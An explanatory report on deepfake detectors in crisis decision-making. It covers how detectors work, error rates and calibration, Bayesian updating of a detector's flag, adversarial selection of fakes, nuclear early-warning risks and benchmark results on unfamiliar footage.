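# Automation bias and deepfake detectors in crisis decisions

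## Deepfake detectors, crisis decisions and overreliance: the basic terms

In March 2026, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in the war with Iran. One team's detection tools found no sign of AI in a video of him at a Jerusalem café, while another team's analysis of his videos gave mixed results, according to Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording generated or altered with AI to give a believable but false impression of what a person said or did, or of what happened. A deepfake detector, or forensic classifier, is a trained model that scores how likely a media file is to be synthetic or manipulated. Platforms, newsrooms and identity-checking services already use such tools. A government with a few hours to decide whether a video of a strike, an order or a leader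 is genuine may well use one too, and would then have to decide how much weight to give the score. There appears to be no published study of national leaders doing this in a real crisis, so the evidence has to come from tests of the tools, experiments with civilians and soldiers, and cases of particular videos in recent wars.

Deepfakes come in several kinds, and the differences matter for detection. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review of the field (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), lists face swaps, reenactment (one person's expressions driving another's face), lip-sync editing, voice cloning and the generation of whole scenes from a text prompt. The first three alter a recording of something that did take place, while whole-scene generation can fabricate the event.

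### From a file to a verdict

Researchers build a detector by giving a model many files labelled "real" or "fake" and adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. In *TwinD*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) adjusted a small part of a large general-purpose image model. They trained it on genuine and fake face images from FaceForensics++, a standard public collection, and on artificial fakes of their own. They paired every fake with the genuine frame behind it and applied the same random blurring and compression to both, so that the two differed only in the manipulation.

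Without such care, a model can learn the wrong cues. If the fakes in a collection happen to be more heavily compressed than the genuine clips, the model can learn to treat heavy compression as a sign of fakery. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026), which describes a suite of 19 face-video detectors, states that many detectors learn the identities of the people in the training videos instead of marks of manipulation, and so do well on that collection and poorly on others.

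People often can't see the traces that a well-trained detector uses. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers short clips of people speaking to a camera or an audience. The volunteers recognised one video generator's clips as fake only a quarter of the time, yet those clips were among the easier ones for several detectors.

In a face swap the best-understood trace is a seam. Software generates a new face and pastes it into a genuine frame, and each pixel of the result is a mixture:

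I = M × F + (1 − M) × B

Here F is the generated face, B is the genuine background, and M is a mask with the value 1 inside the face, 0 outside it and, if the editor softens the edge, intermediate values at the border. The two sides of the border differ slightly in their image statistics. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, argue that the leading frame-by-frame face detectors succeed mainly by finding this mismatch. They took 178 genuine videos and, without using an AI generator, cut out the face, made it 10% brighter and pasted it back with a sharp edge. One leading detector still separated these edits from genuine frames with an AUC above 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine file; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) When they blurred the edge, the face had to be about 60% brighter to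 produce the same result. A press office that lightens a president's face in an editing program might therefore trigger such a detector, although the experiment did not include online compression, which could soften the edge.

A wholly generated scene has no pasted region and so no seam. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that detectors look for traces of changes to an authentic recording, which fabrication does not leave. The *TwinD* results support this concern for existing face detectors. The best of them reached an average AUC of 0.962 on ten collections of pasted faces, but none got above 0.781 on five collections of entirely generated ones.

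But the general point is too strong, because fabrication can also leave traces. Most recent generators work in a compressed internal representation, which a component called a decoder finally turns into pixels. The decoder leaves faint traces in every frame. Yermakov and colleagues passed genuine frames through one such decoder, labelled the output "fake" and added it to the training material. The resulting detector reached 0.956 on the generated faces. Some tools have the reverse weakness. *A Generalizable and Explainable Framework for Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) uses statistics gathered over the whole frame, and its method gets a weaker signal from a face swap than from a fully synthetic video, because most of the pixels in a face swap are genuine. Users therefore need to know which kind of fake a tool was designed to detect, but in a crisis nobody knows in advance which kind they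 are dealing with.

TwinD turns these traces into a score by taking up to 32 evenly spaced frames from a video, finding the face in each, cropping and shrinking it, computing the probability that the crop is fake, and averaging the results. A tool of this type cannot score a video of a missile strike that shows no face. Averaging can also hide a short forgery. If 4 frames score 0.95 and the other 28 score 0.05, the video scores about 0.16, even though those 4 frames may contain the one sentence that matters.

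In the last step, the tool flags the file as fake if its score reaches a threshold, which someone has to choose. In *CivicBench*, a test of detectors on political video, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the tool would flag 5% of genuine clips, reasoning that a fact-checker can follow up only a few false alarms. The user may see the score or only a phrase such as "likely manipulated". With a threshold of 0.5, a file that scored 0.51 and one that scored 0.99 would get the same phrase.

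### Error rates, ranking and calibration

In deepfake detection, "positive" means "fake". A false positive is a genuine file that the tool flags as fake, such as real footage of a bombed hospital. A false negative is a fake that the tool does not flag, such as a forged surrender speech.

A stricter threshold flags fewer genuine files but misses more fakes, sometimes many more. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports results for a detection system at a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of genuine files. Its image detector caught 58% of fakes and its video detector 24%. About three in four fake videos would pass without a flag, so the lack of a flag is very weak evidence that a video is genuine. A flag is much stronger evidence that it is fake. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence as how many times more probable a given result is if the video is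 fake than if it is genuine.

AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing tools but a poor guide to any single verdict. An AUC of 0.94 means that a randomly chosen fake speech will score higher than a randomly chosen genuine one about 94% of the time, but an analyst in a crisis usually has only one speech to judge.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the videos that a well-calibrated tool scores at 0.9, nine in ten are fake. Calibration is separate from ranking, and *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a model can have a near-perfect AUC and still be badly calibrated. If a tool scores every fake at 0.60 and every genuine file at 0.55, its AUC is 1.0, but an official who reads 0.55 as "slightly more likely fake than not" will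 be wrong about every genuine file.

Distribution shift is a difference between the material used to train and tune a detector and the material it now receives. It occurs, for example, when a detector trained on face swaps is given a wholly generated address to the nation. Shykula and colleagues tested a close version of this. One detector's AUC fell from 0.943 on an established collection of manipulated faces to 0.498, no better than chance, on their generated speeches. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found a similarly large drop on generated footage of wars and disasters.

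Shift also changes the false positive rate that a threshold produces, and nothing on the user's screen would show the change. The published detectors that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested had been trained on general video with a target false positive rate of 5%, but they flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of genuine political footage as fake.

Calibration also worsens on fakes from unfamiliar generators. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, fitted a correction to a detector's scores on familiar material, then applied it to fakes from unfamiliar generators. The worse the detector was at telling a generator's fakes from genuine files, the less reliable its stated probabilities were, in an almost perfectly linear relation (a correlation of −0.98). Standard methods easily repaired the scores when labelled examples from the new generator were available. A platform can collect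 such examples over weeks, but a government assessing a video that surfaced that morning will rarely have any.

### Relying on a tool too much or too little

Automation bias means giving an automated aid more weight than its accuracy warrants, in place of one's own checking. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, an essay on military command, describe it as something that "substitutes deference for judgement". It produces two kinds of error:

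- A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice. A minister publicly dismisses a genuine video of a massacre because the detector flagged it.
- An omission error is failing to act because the aid raised no alert. A duty officer receives a forged order to withdraw, sees no flag, and skips the telephone call that would have exposed it.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting an automated aid's advice when following it would give better results. For example, an analyst who has seen a detector misjudge one clip might ignore its correct warning about the next.

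All of these definitions depend on how accurate the aid is. It is not bias to follow a detector that is right often enough on footage of that type, or aversion to overrule one that is close to guessing. Because of distribution shift, the user often cannot tell which case applies. Judging the video by eye may not help much either. In the *DF26* study, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 76.0% of the genuine clips and only 52.6% of the fakes. The clips were five seconds long and had no sound, so these figures probably understate what a specialist can do with a full recording. In a government, "one's own checking" has to go beyond watching the video closely and include steps such as contacting the person shown, finding other footage of the same event, or examining a signed record of the file's origin, such as Content Credentials, where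 one exists.

### What a crisis changes

Time is the most obvious difference. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure among the things that make decisions with AI less reliable, above all when timelines shrink. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, adds that false stories built on synthetic media can spread before the military has a coherent response. The detector TwinD processes about 1,000 frames a second on a single graphics processor, so it scores a video in a fraction of a second once the frames are ready, while a call to an embassy or a new satellite image may take hours. The score is therefore likely to be the first evidence available, and perhaps the only evidence for a while.

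Detector errors can also do serious harm, and no vendor can determine beforehand which kind of error is worse. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes forged orders that tell troops to surrender or retreat, and forged invasion "plans" that serve as a pretext for striking first. It also describes soldiers who are on guard against fakes and ignore a genuine order. If a video seems to show an enemy preparing an attack, a false negative could start a war and a false positive could lead a government to dismiss a real warning. Which is worse depends on what the video shows and what the government would do about it, and a threshold chosen to spare fact-checkers extra work does not account for either.

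A detector may do worse against an opponent's video than its benchmark figures suggest, because an opponent can pick fakes that deceive it and benchmarks don't select for this. Someone who makes fifty versions of a clip and runs them through a detector that catches nine fakes in ten will have about five that pass, and needs only one. Byman and colleagues expected forgers to retrain their generators against each new detector, as writers of malicious software adjust their code to get past antivirus programs. The technology they described in 2023 is now old, but forgers using newer generators have the same incentive. An opponent can also make tiny changes to genuine footage so that detectors flag it as fake, which Cakiroglu and colleagues call framing. Opponents can also declare real evidence fake without altering it, and scholars call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend.

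US military officials have begun to talk about this as a problem of deterrence. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a symposium in Honolulu that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He said the resulting doubt would affect the ability of the United States to "generate that unity of effort" it needs to deter or defend against an attack. His own staff had played pranks with deepfakes that, he said, an outsider probably could not have recognised. The headline's claim about a large conflict goes further than the remarks quoted in the article. The link seems to be deterrence, since an adversary may be more tempted to attack a country that cannot agree on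 what is happening. The article gives no example of a fake that brought two states closer to war. An unnamed US counter-intelligence official made a broader prediction than Bradley's, that AI deception would weaken confidence in all intelligence gathering.

Finally, leaders seldom see the tool itself. Suppose an analyst runs a video through a detector and gets a score of 0.71. The analyst's note reads "flagged as likely fake", the morning brief reads "assessed as fake", and the leader hears that the video is a fake. Each person has shortened the message reasonably, but the score, the threshold and the error rates have all been lost. Extra layers can also help, because each gives someone a chance to ask what kind of footage the tool can handle, but that depends on people being willing to speak up. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that US analysts had become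 less likely to raise concerns about foreign influence operations, because federal staff are sensitive to political leaders' priorities and had concluded that such work was "not going to be a career-enhancing move".

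## How far a detector's result should move a leader's estimate

A video appears online that seems to show a neighbouring state's missiles hitting a hospital. The leader's analysts consider the account that posted it, the state of the conflict and the lack of other reports, and estimate a 20% chance that the video is fake. They then run it through a detector, which either flags it as fake or lets it pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives what their estimate should be after the result.

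### Bayes' rule and the strike video

The rule is simplest in odds. The odds that the video is fake are the probability that it is fake divided by the probability that it is genuine, so a 20% chance becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The update is a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio of the result

Suppose the detector flags 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos. A flag is then eight times as likely for a fake as for a genuine video, so it raises the odds of a fake from 0.25 to 2, or from a probability of 20% to 67%. The detector passes 20% of fakes and 90% of genuine videos, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.22. A pass lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.056, a probability of about 5%.

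Counting videos gives the same answer. Of 1,000 videos like this one, 200 are fake and 800 are genuine. The detector flags 160 of the fakes and 80 of the genuine ones, so 160 of its 240 flags, or two in three, are right. The other 80 flagged videos show real strikes that a government might dismiss. An official who hears that the tool "catches 80% of fakes" could easily mistake that figure for the chance that a flagged video is fake, which here is two in three.

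These figures hold only if the detector's error rates hold for footage of this kind. Suppose the detector wasn't trained on output from the generator that made the fakes now in circulation, and its developers tuned it on cleaner recordings than a shaky phone video of smoke and rubble. On such material it might flag 55% of fakes and 30% of genuine videos. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 and move the estimate from 20% to 31%, while a pass would move it to 14%. Analysts who consider the earlier error rates and these equally likely should average them (67.5% of fakes flagged, 20% of genuine videos), in which case a flag would move their estimate from 20% to 46%.

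### Where the starting 20% comes from

The base rate matters as much as the detector. The table gives the chance that the video is fake after each result, for three starting estimates.

| Before the test | Flag, familiar footage | Pass, familiar footage | Flag, unfamiliar footage | Pass, unfamiliar footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% | 31% | 14% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 65% | 39% |

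A vendor may advertise the share of its detector's flags that were right, but that share depends on the vendor's test material as much as on the tool. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows this with a detector from outside the deepfake field. In two pools of data, where 100% and 82% of the items were of the kind the detector looked for, its flags were right 95.5% of the time on average. In a third pool, where only 10.5% of the items were of that kind, they were right 18.3% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule to the third pool's own figures gives a prediction of 17.7%.

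The base rate of fakes among videos that reach a leader is hard to estimate. The share of fakes among all the videos on a platform is the wrong number, because somebody chose to send this one upwards and an adversary may have had a reason to make it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the related point that, for fraud calls, checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate and make alerts more reliable. In its example, a defence catches 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of harmless calls. If one call in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the alerts are right, but if one in ten thousand is, fewer than 1% are right.

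The starting chance that a strike video is fake is uncertain, because nobody has a long record of such videos from this border at this point in the crisis. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which applies the same rule to missile warnings, acknowledges that figures based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy". *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends giving results over a plausible range of base rates, and a brief to a leader could do the same. If the analysts can say only that the starting chance is between 5% and 50%, a flag on familiar footage raises it to between 30% and 89%.

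### Why the score is not enough

Many tools show a percentage, which readers naturally take as the probability that the item is fake. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on detectors of AI-written text, explains why it may not be. A detector's percentages are calibrated on a collection of examples, and the base rate in that collection may differ from the base rate among the items being checked.

Suppose the detector gives the strike video a score of 0.71, and the developer calibrated it perfectly on a collection in which half the files were fake. To use the score, the analysts have to replace the collection's base rate with their own. The collection's prior odds were 1, so the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.71 / 0.29, or about 2.4. Multiplying that by the analysts' prior odds of 0.25 gives odds of 0.61, or a 38% probability that the video is fake. The tool would label the video "likely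 fake" even though it is more likely genuine.

Correcting for a detector's error rates works only if those rates were measured on comparable material. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), a detector called UnivFD wrongly flagged as few as 0.2% of real smartphone photos when researchers set its threshold with an older collection of fakes, and 39.1% when they used a modern one. At the 39.1% rate, a flag would raise a 20% estimate that a file is fake only to 39%, even if the detector caught every fake. So the leader's staff need to know how often the tool flags fakes and how often it flags genuine files, both measured on recent footage with the same kind of scene, the same compression and similar cameras. They also need to know the size of the test, because a rate measured on a few dozen clips could be well off.

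Automation bias here means using a larger likelihood ratio than the tool's accuracy justifies. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, an interview in Texas National Security Review, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes people treating an algorithm that is right 80% of the time as though it were right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. If a detector is 80% accurate on both fake and genuine videos, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise a leader's estimate that a video is fake from 20% to 50%. A leader who believes the detector is 95% accurate would use a ratio of 19 and arrive at 83%. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, using a ratio closer to 1 than the tool's accuracy justifies.

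### Two detectors and one mistake

A cautious leader may ask for a second detector. If it has the same error rates as the first and also flags the video, the new estimate depends on how the two tools' errors are related. If the errors are independent, the analysts can multiply the odds by 8 twice, which raises them from 0.25 to 16 and the probability of a fake to 94%. If the two tools make exactly the same errors, the second was bound to flag whatever the first flagged, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 67%.

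Detectors trained on similar data probably fall somewhere between, because they have learned similar traces and are likely to misjudge the same unusual but genuine footage. Yermakov and colleagues found that the leading face detectors mostly look for a pasted edge, which suggests that a press office's clumsy retouching could set off several of them at once. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) caution in their review of the field, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, that agreement between signals is informative only when one understands how they depend on each other.

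One study provides data for estimating the dependence between detectors, though it covers still images. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran three public detectors on 2,000 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. At least one detector flagged 95.7% of the fakes and 20.7% of the real photographs. Requiring two flags cut these figures to 69.5% and 1.7%, which removed most of the false alarms but also lost about a quarter of the detected fakes.

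The three detectors wrongly flagged 336, 110 and 1 of the real photographs. If their errors had been independent, about 19 real photographs would have drawn two flags, but 33 did. The number of fakes with at least two flags was almost exactly what independence predicts. Two flags therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 42, instead of about 74 under independence. In the strike-video example, that would put the probability that the video is fake at 91% instead of 95%. The difference is modest, but these detectors had different designs or training collections, and the real photographs all came from one old source. Two products built on the same public dataset could have errors that overlap much more. Ali also notes that a stricter threshold on a single detector makes a similar trade, with fewer false alarms but more missed fakes, and did not test whether two detectors do better.

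Combining detectors can make alerts less reliable if the combination flags too many real images. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of image detectors had 9.4 times the false positive rate of a single detector in the same test. If one in every hundred images were fake, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

People's judgments are not always independent evidence either. An analyst who starts at 20% partly because the smoke "looks wrong" should not count a detector's flag in full if the detector responds to the same smoke. Similarly, three news outlets that all rely on one forensic company are not three independent sources.

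### An opponent who picks the video

The calculations so far treat fakes as random draws from a collection, but an adversary who can test versions against the detector will post one that passes. If the fakes that reach the public pass as often as genuine videos do, which here means 90% of the time, both results have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimated probability that the video is fake stays at 20% whatever the detector reports. If the adversary releases only fakes that are certain to pass, a pass raises the estimate slightly, to 22%.

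The government seldom knows how careful the adversary was. Suppose the makers of half the fakes in circulation tested them against this detector, so that it now flags only 40% of all fakes. A flag still raises the estimate to 50%, because the detector rarely flags genuine videos, but a pass lowers it only to 14%, compared with 5% if no fakes had been tested. Testing by adversaries therefore undermines a pass more than a flag. Adversaries can undermine a flag by getting the detector to flag genuine footage, which raises the false positive rate.

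A detector can also change how often people lie. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) model a game between a sender, who knows a fact and may misreport it, and a receiver, who must guess the truth. A detector is more likely to raise an alarm when the sender lies than when the sender is honest. Both players know how likely an alarm is in each case, and the sender always gains when the receiver guesses wrong. If the receiver's starting belief is strong enough, the receiver's best strategy is to ignore both the message and the alarm.

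In between, the detector's setting matters. They proved that when the receiver's two possible mistakes are equally harmful, a detector that catches lies more often than it clears honest messages makes the sender honest at least half the time, and one with the opposite balance makes the sender honest at most half the time. The strike-video detector has the opposite balance, since it catches 80% of fakes and clears 90% of genuine videos. So do tools tuned to spare fact-checkers false alarms. Real adversaries do not know a government's error rates, and the game allows only two possible facts and two possible messages, so the result is a reason to doubt a fixed base rate but not a guide to choosing a threshold. A base rate of 20% from last year's crisis reflects how people behaved when facing last year's detector, and may not hold for a different one.

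### When to act on the estimate

Whether a 5% chance of a fake is low enough depends on what the leader intends to do. Call the probability that the video is genuine p. Acting on it, say by bombing the launch site, has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the harm of acting on a fake. Holding back has an expected cost of p times the harm of not acting on a genuine video. Acting is the better choice when

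p / (1 − p) > harm of acting on a fake / harm of not acting on a genuine video

The same reasoning applies to any classifier whose errors are not equally harmful, which is the subject of Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If bombing a neighbour over a forgery would be 20 times as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered, the leader needs odds above 20 to 1 that the video is genuine, or a probability above 95.2%. When the detector passes familiar footage, the odds are 18 to 1, or 94.7%, so the leader should hold back. When it passes unfamiliar footage, the probability is about 86%.

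The half-point gap should not be given much weight. A pass would have cleared the bar if the analysts had started from an 18% chance of a fake instead of 20%, and no analyst can tell those two figures apart. The comparison of harms is even less precise. The calculation does show which decisions the detector can affect. On familiar footage, starting from a 20% chance of a fake, the chance that the video is genuine is 33% after a flag and 94.7% after a pass. The result matters only for an action whose threshold lies between those numbers. If ordering civilians into shelters would do a tenth as much harm when the video is fake as staying put would do when it is genuine, the threshold is 9%, and the order should go out even after a flag. On unfamiliar footage, the detector matters only for thresholds between 69% and 86%.

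A genuine recording can also mislead, since a real video may show another hospital or last year's war. A detector's pass is evidence only that nobody synthesised or altered the file. Jia and colleagues distinguish a file's origin from the truth of claims about it, and add that a score strong enough to move a file to the front of the review queue may be far too weak to support a public accusation.

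### When to wait

Another source is worth waiting for if it could change the decision and the delay would do less harm than the mistakes the source would prevent. Suppose the leader who has a pass and a 94.7% chance that the video is genuine counts the harm of not responding to a genuine strike as 1 and the harm of acting on a fake as 20. Not responding then does 0.95 units of harm on average. A satellite image due in three hours would confirm 90% of genuine strikes and, because of old damage at the site, would seem to confirm 5% of fake ones. If the leader waits and acts only on confirmation, the average harm is 0.15, plus any harm from the delay. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay does less than 0.8 units of harm, which is four-fifths of the harm of never responding to a genuine strike.

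The image is worth so much because the leader is near the threshold, where a wrong move in either direction does serious harm and the evidence hardly favours one over the other. Had the estimate stood at 99%, the same image would have saved only about 0.09. A second detector with the same blind spots would save nothing, whatever the estimate. A call to the hospital, a contact across the border or a hotline to the other government would each be a better second check, because they fail for different reasons than a detector does. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Wilde (2025) similarly argues for strengthening institutional backstops against deepfakes rather than digital ones.

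A retaliatory air raid can usually wait three hours for the image. Some decisions, such as whether to intercept incoming missiles, must be made sooner, although a government would hardly rely on an online video for that.

### Nuclear warning, where delay may cost most

Waiting is hardest when a nuclear attack may be under way. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), a *Foreign Affairs* article, describes two ways AI could make a mistaken launch more likely. First, American officials verifying a warning may look at social media and foreign news as well as satellite data, and a deepfake might lead them to read a Russian missile test as the start of an attack. Second, an AI system that interprets warning data might report a nonexistent attack to officers inclined to defer to it. Both risks matter more because US and Russian forces can launch on warning, before any missile lands,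 which leaves minutes to judge. An American president needs no one's agreement to order a launch, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

Dumbacher cites the night in 1983 when a Soviet system reported an American strike and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. That error involved no deepfake, and Dumbacher gives no case of a forged video bringing a state close to launching. A fake would also have to survive comparison with radar and infrared satellites, but it would not have to persuade anyone on its own. During the Cold War, the North American air defence command in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a tense week the intelligence might already look positive, so one faulty sensor could supply the second sign.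 A convincing fake video of an enemy mobilising could add to that tension.

The closest thing to a historical case is a wider disinformation campaign. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites the scholar Polina Sinovets's argument that Moscow risked war with NATO in October 2022 by spreading false claims about a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material.

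Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons for and against alarm about algorithms that warn of attack. Developers would have to train them on simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones. Enemies could hack or spoof them, and a state that trusted them completely might dismiss its watch officers, leaving no one to doubt a false alarm as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. On the other hand, militaries want their weapons to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control of them. Tired people also make mistakes. An algorithm that recognised a launch sooner would give a leader more time to think, which might expose a false alarm. Horowitz considers the evidence too thin to settle whether alarm is justified.

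Dumbacher and Horowitz both worry about simulated training data, but only Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning altogether. In the interview, Horowitz replies, in effect, that human watch officers learn from the same simulations, so the fair comparison is with how well those officers do the job now. His argument is strong for missile launches, which look fairly alike from one case to the next, but weaker for deepfakes, because forgers change their methods and choose what to release.

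Other writers are similarly divided. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect it to overload decision-makers with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation. A Nuclear Threat Initiative study (NTI, 2025) lists improved confidence in warnings among AI's opportunities and new pathways to nuclear escalation among its risks.

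Much of the disagreement depends on how much harm delay would do. A state with a secure second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so it loses less by waiting. Not acting on a genuine warning is therefore less harmful for such a state, while acting on a false one is still catastrophic. If acting on a false warning were 1,000 times as harmful as not acting on a genuine one, the leader would need 99.9% confidence to act. Getting there from 80% would take evidence 250 times as probable under a real attack as under a fake one, and a detector's pass on familiar footage provides a factor of 4.5. Dumbacher reaches the same conclusion for the United States, arguing that because it can strike second, it should put accuracy before speed, and that the law might require time for intelligence staff to check the information behind a launch decision.

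States that fear losing their arsenal in a first strike face the opposite pressure, and Horowitz expects them to be the most tempted by risky automation. In the interview, he names North Korea as a bigger worry than the United States. The same fear would make a forged video of an approaching attack more dangerous in these states, because their governments would have less time to check it and more to lose by doing so.

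Horowitz describes an early period of overconfidence in these tools and a later one of too little trust, after which training might bring people's trust into line with the tools' accuracy. He suggests that slightly too little trust could be a useful hedge in detecting missile attacks. Whether this holds for deepfake detectors depends on the result. A leader who doubts a finding that a video is real will be slower to act on it, but one who doubts a correct warning that an attack video is fake is more likely to respond as if the attack were real.

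## Benchmark tests of accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar footage

A government needs a detector's false positive and false negative rates to apply Bayes' rule to a flag, and it will usually have to take them from someone else's tests. Many of those tests use fakes that researchers made themselves, often with the same few programs that produced the training material. Detectors do worse on other material, and the drop in accuracy varies considerably with the detector, the generator and the kind of scene.

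### Fakes that people had doubts about

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from media that somebody had already questioned. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit site where journalists and fact-checkers, and later the general public, could submit a file to check whether AI had made it. The researchers added posts from X that users had marked as possibly manipulated. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It covers 52 languages, although 78.7% of it is in English.

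Seven people labelled the files as real, fake or unknown and discarded the unknowns. They searched for the original source, consulted published fact-checks and looked for signs such as lips out of step with the words. When the team's leader relabelled a tenth of the material, the two labels differed for 6.6% of the videos, but one person chose "real" and the other "fake" for only 2.1%. Users tended to submit files they could not judge, so both the genuine and the fake ones are probably harder to classify than the average clip online. This difficulty is an advantage of the test, because the videos that reach a leader's staff have usually puzzled someone too.

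The researchers ran three open-source video detectors on the collection and compared the results with those from the collections the detectors' developers had used. They then retrained each detector on 60% of the new material and tested it on the rest.

| Video detector | AUC on earlier test collections | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after retraining on part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
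| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Best commercial tool | – | 0.79 | – |

Chandra and colleagues report that the AUC of open-source video detectors fell by 50% on average. The figures in the table average 0.93 before and 0.55 after, a fall of about 41%, so the published percentage looks too high. Both percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The detectors' margin over guessing shrank from 0.43 to 0.05, about a ninth of its earlier size.

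The gains from retraining suggest that outdated training material caused much of the problem, at least for GenConViT and FTCN. The two parts of the collection date from the same year and probably share many generators, so the gains show how much recent labelled examples can help. They are weaker evidence of how well a detector will perform on footage from next year's generators.

Seven companies also let the researchers test 22 commercial models, six of them for video. The best video model classified 78% of videos correctly. It caught 77% of the fakes, and 77% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 21% of the genuine videos, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3.7, less than half the 8 in the hospital example. A leader who initially put the chance that a video was fake at 20% should raise it to 48% after a flag and lower it to 7% after a pass. The test results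 slightly overstate the model's performance because the researchers left out any file that a tool failed to process.

### Newer tools and newer fakes

Detectors and generators have both improved since then, and *Deepfake-Eval-2024* contains nothing made after 2024. The most direct attempt to keep up is BitMind Forensics, the product that *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* evaluates. An open online competition pays some participants to generate fakes that fool current detectors and others to submit better detectors. BitMind, which sells the product, builds dated versions of it from the winning entries.

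BitMind tested three successive versions of its video detector on clips from recent generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The AUC rose from 0.864 for the November 2025 version to 0.904 for the January 2026 version and 0.936 for the April 2026 version. The generators were unfamiliar only to the November version. The later versions had trained on other clips from the same generator families, so the rise in AUC measures how quickly BitMind catches up with new generators. A better test of performance on future fakes used videos and images that participants made more than two months after the April version was finished. That version flagged 80.0% of the 17,039 videos and 92.3% of the 16,068 images. The set contained no genuine files, so it cannot be used to measure the false positive rate.

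BitMind tested the April version of its own detector on the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* videos. At its ordinary threshold, the detector flagged 224 of 385 fakes and 59 of 429 genuine clips, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.2 for a flag and 0.49 for a pass. If a clip had an estimated 20% chance of being fake, a flag would raise that to 51% and a pass would lower it to 11%. The detector's AUC of 0.822 was slightly higher than that of the best commercial tool from 2024, but the comparison favours BitMind's because the fakes were more than a year older than the detector.

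Even a detector with very wide training can perform worse on a particular generator. On a panel of 21 image generators, BitMind's image detector separated real from fake almost perfectly for 18 of them, but its AUC fell to 0.856 for one called Hourglass. Hourglass generates pixels directly, without the decoder that leaves faint traces in the output of most current generators, and the company suspects that its detector partly relies on those traces. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the detector had no trouble with some other generators that also lack a decoder.

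Comparisons between products are rarer. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on the same 100 still images, 79 fake and 21 real. The images were chosen to be difficult, and most were small and heavily compressed. The median AUC was 0.900 for the five commercial services, 0.632 for seven general-purpose AI models that can read images, such as Gemini and Claude, and 0.566 for 24 free detectors. The best service, Neural Defend, reached 0.979.

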